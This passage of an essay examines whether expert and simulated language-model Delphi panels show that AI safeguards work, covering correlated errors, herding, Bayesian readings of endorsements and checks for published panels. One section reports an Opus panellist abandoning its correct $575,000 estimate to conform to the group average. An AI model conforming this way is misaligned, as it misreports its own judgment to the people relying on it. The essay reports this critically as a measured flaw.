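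A human engineer on a panel may have seen failures that a lawyer on the panel has never heard of. Telling a language model that it is an engineer gives it no new information, although it may draw on different parts of what it learned in training. Five personas are therefore closer to one well-read person answering five times than to five people. Using a hundred personas would reduce random variation but not the model's systematic error. Using models from several companies is better, but these also learn from much of the same text.

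Stronger personas do not fully solve the problem. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a study of language models in political discussions, reports that building personas from people's real survey answers raised the simulated groups' initial diversity of views from 7.5 to 27.7, compared with about 19 for human groups. After discussion, human groups agreed more about both the relevant considerations and their preferred policies, while the simulated groups agreed more only about the considerations.

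### A question with two meanings

The most useful result in *Scalable Delphi* came from a disagreement between human experts and simulated panels about ransomware. Panellists had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

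The lower figure was a reasonable answer to the question as worded. The human panel had not exposed the ambiguity because its members had all read the question the same way. Lorenz and Fritz found it by reading the panellists' reasons and the working that the models produce before they answer. They needed the working because the Opus panellists' written reasons never mentioned the multiplication. When the researchers reworded the question to cover only victims who pay, every panellist's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. The two readings differ by a factor of 3.3, and the estimate of ransom losses would differ by the same factor.

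The feedback round made the Opus panel's answers worse. One Opus panellist had read the question as the human experts did and answered $575,000. After learning that the panel's average was $254,000, it cut its answer to $275,000 and explained that it had been "an outlier on the high side". This herding removed the panel's only answer to the question the organisers meant to ask. The GPT-5.1 panellist in the same position kept its answer and suggested that the others had confused the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

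The human experts mentioned the group's answers in fewer than 1% of their written reasons, compared with about half for the language models. An organiser who searched the human experts' comments for herding would have found almost no sign of it, even though the spread of their answers also fell by about a quarter between rounds.

The reasons panels give don't always explain why they disagree. The GPT-5.1 panel estimated that 27 groups would attack if AI could solve the hardest tasks, while the Opus panel estimated 175 and the human panel 30. The two simulated panels' estimates were very different even though both listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

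### Whether matching people shows accuracy

Lorenz and Fritz repeated three human studies with simulated panels and found that the panels agreed with people on most quantities. They treat this agreement as supporting evidence, not proof, because the human experts may be wrong.

In the pilot, the two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average, more than either simulated panel differed from Group A. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of Group A and Opus within 13. SaferAI's own simulated experts, however, had resembled the more cautious humans. When human panels disagree this much, a simulated panel has a good chance of matching one of them, so a match is weak evidence that the simulated panel is accurate and doesn't show which humans are right.

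Language models also learn from what experts write. A panel of them using the medical literature of 2008 would very likely have recommended compression stockings for stroke patients, as doctors did, and for the same mistaken reason. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They propose publishing predictions of cyber trial results before the trials take place, as forecasters did for the biology trial. This would test a panel on something much closer to the question of interest than hacking scores are.

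### What cheap repetition allows

A human panel can take up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. The simulated ransomware panel took 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus. At that price, organisers can run experiments that would be impractical with people, because people cannot forget a document once they have read it.

Lorenz and Fritz withheld parts of the briefing to find out which ones mattered. When they hid the names of both the AI agents and the task sets, the correlation with the true success rates fell to 0.30 on one set and below zero on the other two. Restoring the agents' names produced most of the recovery, while describing the tasks made hardly any difference. They also gave observations from after 2018 to a simulated version of the ice-sheet panel, and its median estimates fell by 11–28%.

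An organiser could run the same experiment on the hypothetical filter that ten experts expected to block 90% of attacks, using a simulated panel with and without the manufacturer's test. If the estimate fell from 90% to 55% without the test, she would know that the simulated panel's agreement depended on that one document. If hiding the manufacturer's name had the same effect, the panel would be judging the company's reputation rather than its filter. Neither result would prove that human experts reason the same way, but she could use either one to decide what to ask them.

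Someone who can rerun a panel of language models for $11 can also try 20 wordings and publish the one that gives the most convenient answer, much as organisers can choose a consensus threshold after seeing the data. Registering the questions, the briefing and the choice of models in advance would prevent this, as would publishing every run. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the spread of the first-round answers and the gap between different companies' models, because feedback makes the final answers look more certain than they are.

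## When agreement among experts is evidence that a safeguard works

An official who reads that 80% of a panel endorses a safeguard usually has no outcome to check the panel's judgment against. Only some of the eight cases below had such an outcome.

| Case | Question asked | Who answered | Feedback | Known outcome? | What the comparison showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND experiments, 1968 | Almanac figures | Students | Median and quartiles | Yes | Answers converged far more than they improved |
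| Appropriateness panels | Which patients should have heart surgery or a hysterectomy | Three panels of nine doctors per operation | Everyone's ratings, then a meeting | No | One panel could class twice as many operations as inappropriate as another |
| Medical consensus and trials | Whether treatments help | Doctors on panels and guideline committees | Usually a meeting | Yes, often years later | Trials supported the carotid panel but overturned other accepted practices |
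| Cooke's classical model | Quantities in the experts' own fields | Specialists | Group discussion, on the ice-sheet panel | For test questions only | Weighting experts by their test answers won in 26 of 33 studies |
| Uuk and colleagues | Whether 27 AI safeguards would be effective | 76 experts | None | No | Three safeguards ranked highest, with no estimate of how much they help |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | How much harm 24 AI risks would do | 272 experts | Histograms and comments | Not before 2030 | Estimates fell when panellists imagined unspecified "pragmatic mitigations" |
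| Biological risk | How many novices would complete laboratory tasks | 77 forecasters | None before the result | Yes | Every group expected too many novices with AI to succeed |
| Cyber risk | How much AI helps attackers | Security experts and language models | Discussion or group averages | For hacking scores only | Two human groups with the same task settled on different answers |

Doctors agreed about both carotid surgery and compression stockings, but later trials supported only the surgery. The level of agreement did not distinguish the experts who were right from those who were wrong, so a reader needs to know where the agreement came from.

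### How many independent opinions a panel is worth

Suppose *n* experts each estimate how much a safeguard reduces a risk. Each estimate has an error with variance *V*, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, perhaps because both have read the same papers. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of *n* variances of *V* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rV*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's mean:

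*V*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

The mean of *m* independent estimates has a variance of *V*/*m*. The two variances are equal when

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

so the panel carries as much information as *m* independent experts. However many people join, *m* never exceeds 1/*r*.

| Correlation between experts' errors | 10 experts are worth | 76 experts are worth | 272 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
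| 0 | 10 | 76 | 272 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

These correlations are illustrative. Neither of the two large AI panels could measure its own correlation, because that requires questions with known answers. But the pattern holds for any sizeable correlation. At 0.3, going from 76 experts to 272 adds less than a tenth of an independent opinion. Even the 34 people who rated environmental harm in the MIT study would be equivalent to 3.1 independent opinions.

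In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly when the sources are dependent. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, ten similar experts are worth two or three independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation between about 0.26 and 0.44 in the formula.

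Adding experts who have different evidence helps much more than adding experts from the same profession. Suppose an organiser recruits ten people from each of two professions, with a correlation of 0.3 within each profession and none between them. Each group is worth 2.7 independent experts, so the 20 people together are worth 5.4, which is more than 272 people from one profession would be worth.

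As with herding, the spread of the answers makes the panel look more precise than it is. If each of 76 experts has a typical error of 20 percentage points and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, their answers to one question will have a standard deviation of only about 17 points. The panel's mean will typically be off by 11 points, but the usual formula for independent answers would give an error of about 2.

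The formula also leaves out any constant bias, like the *b* in the first section's equation. If people who work on AI safeguards overrate them by 15 points on average, the panel's typical error rises from 11 points to 19.

### What an endorsement is worth

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, reports a point made by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A second expert's agreement adds weight to a claim only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. For a panel that endorses a safeguard,

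odds that it works afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of endorsing a working safeguard ÷ chance of endorsing a useless one).

Here are two invented panels and a reader who starts at 50%.

| | Generous panel | Selective panel |
|---|---|---|
| Working safeguards it endorses | 95% | 80% |
| Useless safeguards it endorses | 80% | 30% |
| Probability that a safeguard works, after an endorsement | 54% | 73% |
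| Probability that it works, after a rejection | 20% | 22% |

The selective panel rejects one in five safeguards that work, four times as many as the generous panel, but its endorsement is much stronger evidence that a safeguard works. About six endorsements from independent generous panels would provide as much evidence as one from the selective panel. The generous panel's rejections are informative, however, because it rarely rejects a safeguard that works.

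Nobody knows how often any panel on AI safeguards approves safeguards that work or ones that don't, but there are estimates for medical panels. By Shekelle's figures, the heart surgery panels rated 99% of sound operations and 32% of unsound ones as something other than "inappropriate". If estimates based on the panels' own ratings can be trusted, a reader who gave an operation a 50% chance of being sound would raise that to 76% on learning that a panel hadn't rated it "inappropriate".

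A reader can still use the published results to set an upper limit on how likely an endorsed safeguard is to work. Let *q* be the share of the listed safeguards that work and *E* the share that the panel endorses. Even if the panel endorses every safeguard that works, only *q*/*E* of those it endorses will work. If half of 27 safeguards work and a panel endorses 24 of them, an endorsement can raise the probability that a safeguard works from 50% to at most 56%. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, the feasibility ratings were nearly unanimous. If a reader counts all 27 safeguards as endorsed, *E* is 100% and an endorsement doesn't change her estimate.

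The same reasoning can make unanimity less persuasive than agreement among all but a few. Miller calculates that if each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, at least 90 will accept it 99% of the time, but all 100 will do so less than 1% of the time. Unanimity in a large group is therefore a sign that its members may not be judging independently.

Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that a consensus with some dissent is often stronger evidence for a theory than unanimity. According to a University of York summary, the argument rests on a model in which scientists are fallible and open to social influence.

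| Result | If the safeguard works | If it is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Open panel: everyone endorses it | 10% | 0% |
| Open panel: most endorse it, a few dissent | 70% | 20% |
| Panel that follows its leader: everyone endorses it | 90% | 70% |

If half of all panels follow a leader and outsiders can't tell which, a reader who starts out 50% confident that a safeguard works would be 59% confident after a unanimous endorsement. She would be 78% confident after an endorsement with a few dissenters, because it could only have come from a panel whose members didn't follow a leader.

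### When consensus indicates knowledge

Miller argues that someone who cannot check a claim may infer that it is true from experts' agreement only when the experts' knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. This means ruling out three other explanations: that the experts had reasons to agree whether or not the claim was true, that they were right by luck, and that something misled them all.

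Experts can also appear to agree for other reasons. For example, the leading geneticists who wrote a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation disagreed about safe doses but hid this, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject. They also thought the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. A Delphi with anonymous answers makes such concealment harder, provided the organisers publish how many people gave each answer.

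Miller sets three conditions, which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Agreement is evidence only if the experts mean the same thing by their words and share standards of proof, which Miller calls social calibration. Delegates at a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo agreed on a text about "women's empowerment" and "family planning" that, on one account, left the meaning of those terms open. The MIT panellists who imagined different "pragmatic mitigations" had the same problem.

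The consensus must also rest on several kinds of evidence that all seem to support it, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. Miller calls this apparent consilience. For example, counts of faults found, incident records and experience with audits in another industry might all suggest that outside audits of AI systems help.

Finally, the experts must be socially diverse. Miller imagines that several kinds of studies all find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of them. The evidence is still varied, but it no longer supports much confidence. The agreement would be more convincing if it included researchers without ties to the industry.

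Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* explains that other philosophers dispute parts of this account. Jacob Stegenga thinks social diversity is useful but not necessary, because rigorous methods of assessing evidence can keep personal bias in check. Too much diversity could make it harder to hold everyone to the same standard. This may be right for a drug with twenty trials, but experts on AI safeguards have few such methods, so social diversity matters more.

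Miriam Solomon's objection is more serious for AI panels. She argues that scientists have often reached a consensus because unrelated influences happened to push them toward the same conclusion. Aviezer Tucker had argued that a large and varied group that agrees without coercion probably shares knowledge, because many different biases are unlikely to produce the same belief. Miller sides with Solomon, citing doctors' mistaken belief, for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an influential paper against the theory that bacteria caused them, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies profited from selling antacids.

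This also weakens Miller's diversity condition. On a panel about compulsory audits, auditors would gain business, campaigners want more scrutiny of companies, academics want access to the models, and a large company may welcome a cost that its smaller rivals can't afford. All four groups could endorse audits even if audits prevented nothing. An organiser therefore needs people whose interests conflict on the question, such as a developer who would have to delay a product and an insurer who pays for incidents.

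The historian Naomi Oreskes recommends checking how well the evidence supports the agreed theory, including whether its predictions have come true. Miller replies that the consensus then adds nothing, since a well-supported theory would be just as credible if only a minority accepted it. Miller's own account has part of the same problem, because an official who could tell whether the evidence for a safeguard was varied and complete would have less need of a panel. The official can at least ask the panellists to list their evidence and see how often the same study comes up.

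Miller also objects to treating independence as the only criterion, and the objection applies to the formula for correlated opinions as well. Experts who rely on one another's results may know more together than people who work alone. Suppose ten isolated experts have typical errors of 40 points, while ten others have all seen one good test of a filter, which halves their errors to 20 points but gives those errors a correlation of 0.3. The typical error of the isolated group's mean is 12.6 points, and the other group's is 12.2. The second group lost most of its independence by sharing the test but ended up slightly more accurate. If the test had been misleading, like the manufacturer's test that ten experts relied on in the first section, sharing it would have made the group less accurate.

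A lack of consensus is weak evidence against a safeguard. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, cites many cases where science progressed while scientists disagreed, and concludes that consensus has no special status as a sign of truth. If a panel splits evenly on whether a filter will work, the official has learned that the question is open, and a test of the filter may be worth paying for.

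### Checks for a published panel

Based on these arguments, readers can apply seven checks to a published panel. The last column shows the results for the survey of 27 safeguards, the AI exercise that comes closest to asking what works.

| Check | What to look for | Survey by Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private first answers | Results from before anyone saw the group's view | Yes, since there was only one round |
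| Separate evidence | What each expert relied on, and how many relied on the same source | Partly: experts could give reasons |
| Effect sizes | A number and a range, for a stated risk and level of enforcement | No |
| Threshold fixed in advance | A rule for what counts as agreement, dated before the first answers | Cut-offs appear with the results, not in the methods |
| Results by subgroup | Separate figures for each profession and type of employer | Partly: a chart of preferred combinations |
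| Test questions | Scores on similar questions with known answers | No |
| Rejected safeguards | Proposals that the panel thought would not work | Partly: support varied by type of risk |

The experts' reasons for their ratings filled about 120 pages. Many of those who favoured incident reporting compared it to successful reporting systems in other industries, such as aviation. This argument is sensible, but it is still a single argument even when many experts make it. If AI incidents differ from near misses in aviation in an important way, for instance because companies can't agree on what an incident is, these experts will all be wrong for the same reason.

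The researchers singled out eight safeguards that more than 40% of the experts had included in their preferred combinations and that more than half rated as effective for each type of risk. These cut-offs are reasonable, but different ones would have produced a longer or shorter list. The rating scale can also affect how much consensus a panel appears to reach. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point scales, all with a 75% threshold for consensus. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, though the number of points that counted as agreement also differed between the scales.

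Subgroup results need enough people in each group. Schifano and Niederberger cite advice to analyse groups separately when each has 15 to 20 members. The survey had 29 specialists in AI safety, but only 14 in discrimination, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in weapons of mass destruction and eight in critical infrastructure. Schifano and Niederberger also report that mixed panels generally reach consensus on fewer points than uniform ones. Agreement on a mixed panel should therefore count for more than agreement on a uniform one, and an organiser who wants a long list of agreed safeguards has a reason to invite similar people.

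Nonresponse can also shrink a subgroup. Uuk and colleagues approached 303 experts, and 25% completed the survey. About 52 of those approached (17.2%) worked in industry, and six of them responded, a rate of about 12% compared with 28% for everyone else. The researchers suggest that academics and non-profit staff may be more worried about AI risks than people in industry are. Another 29 people started the long questionnaire but didn't finish it, and the researchers left their answers out of the analysis.

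Respondents were more willing to reject safeguards than the survey's feasibility ratings suggest. Support for filtering a model's inputs and outputs ranged from 51% for one type of risk to 84% for another. If respondents had simply approved of anything labelled a safeguard, support would have been similar for every risk. Support for protecting whistleblowers varied much less, from 66% to 75%, which may mean that such protection helps equally with every risk or that respondents thought less about each one. Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement on some questions is a reason to trust experts where they do agree, because it shows that they are willing to disagree.

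The seven checks don't deserve equal weight. Only test questions measure accuracy, and an official needs effect sizes to compare a safeguard's benefit with its cost. The official could reasonably conclude from the 2024 survey that incident reporting and outside audits deserve a trial before less popular ideas.

### Consensus as coordination or legitimacy

Organisers can also defend a consensus as a way to coordinate, even if it doesn't show what works. People who have to act together may need an agreed answer more than the best one. MIT Sloan quotes Peter Slattery, a co-author of the MIT Delphi study, describing its aim as finding out "who needs to do what differently, and in what sort of coordination".

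Suppose twelve AI companies are choosing between three forms for reporting incidents. All three are adequate, but the reports are much more useful if everyone fills in the same one. A panel that settles on one form has solved the problem, even if another was slightly better, because the benefit comes from the agreement itself. But if the same companies agree on a filter that blocks 40% of attacks, their agreement doesn't raise that percentage.

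Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel, whose work Miller reviews, distinguish consensus within science from "interface consensus" on questions that arise between science and policy. They argue that ordinary research seldom answers such questions, so a consensus meeting can contribute by giving an answer and explaining the reasoning behind it. Some questions in AI policy are of this kind, such as how many days a company should have to report an incident.

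Solomon criticized the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, and others defended them. She argued that a consensus statement is premature while the evidence is insufficient and redundant once it is clear, and that the conferences usually missed the short period in between. She accepted that they help spread information and give it public legitimacy, but not that they uncover truths any faster. The evidence on AI safeguards is mostly still thin, so her argument suggests paying for tests before holding conferences.

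A rule's legitimacy depends on whether the people it affects had a fair hearing. John Beatty and Alfred Moore propose that a scientific community should tolerate dissent about a theory and seek agreement only that the deliberation was adequate. An AI company could oppose compulsory audits and still accept that a panel had properly considered its objections. That acceptance would make an audit requirement easier to enforce, but it would not be evidence that audits prevent incidents.

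A joint statement may not reflect what its signatories believe. Miller treats a consensus as a commitment to let a claim stand as the group's position, which members can make for practical reasons while privately doubting the claim. Negotiators often do this. It becomes a problem when an official reads a negotiated text as if each signatory had separately judged that the safeguard works.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann warn that demanding consensus before acting can silence legitimate dissent and set a standard that science often can't meet. An official with good test results for a cheap filter doesn't need 80% of a panel to agree before requiring the filter.

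The 2024 survey would give a rule little legitimacy, because the researchers chose respondents for their expertise and not to represent the companies or the public that the rule would affect. Uuk and colleagues did not claim that it would, and they caution that experts who think a safeguard would reduce a risk do not necessarily support adopting it, because the survey left out most of the safeguards' drawbacks.
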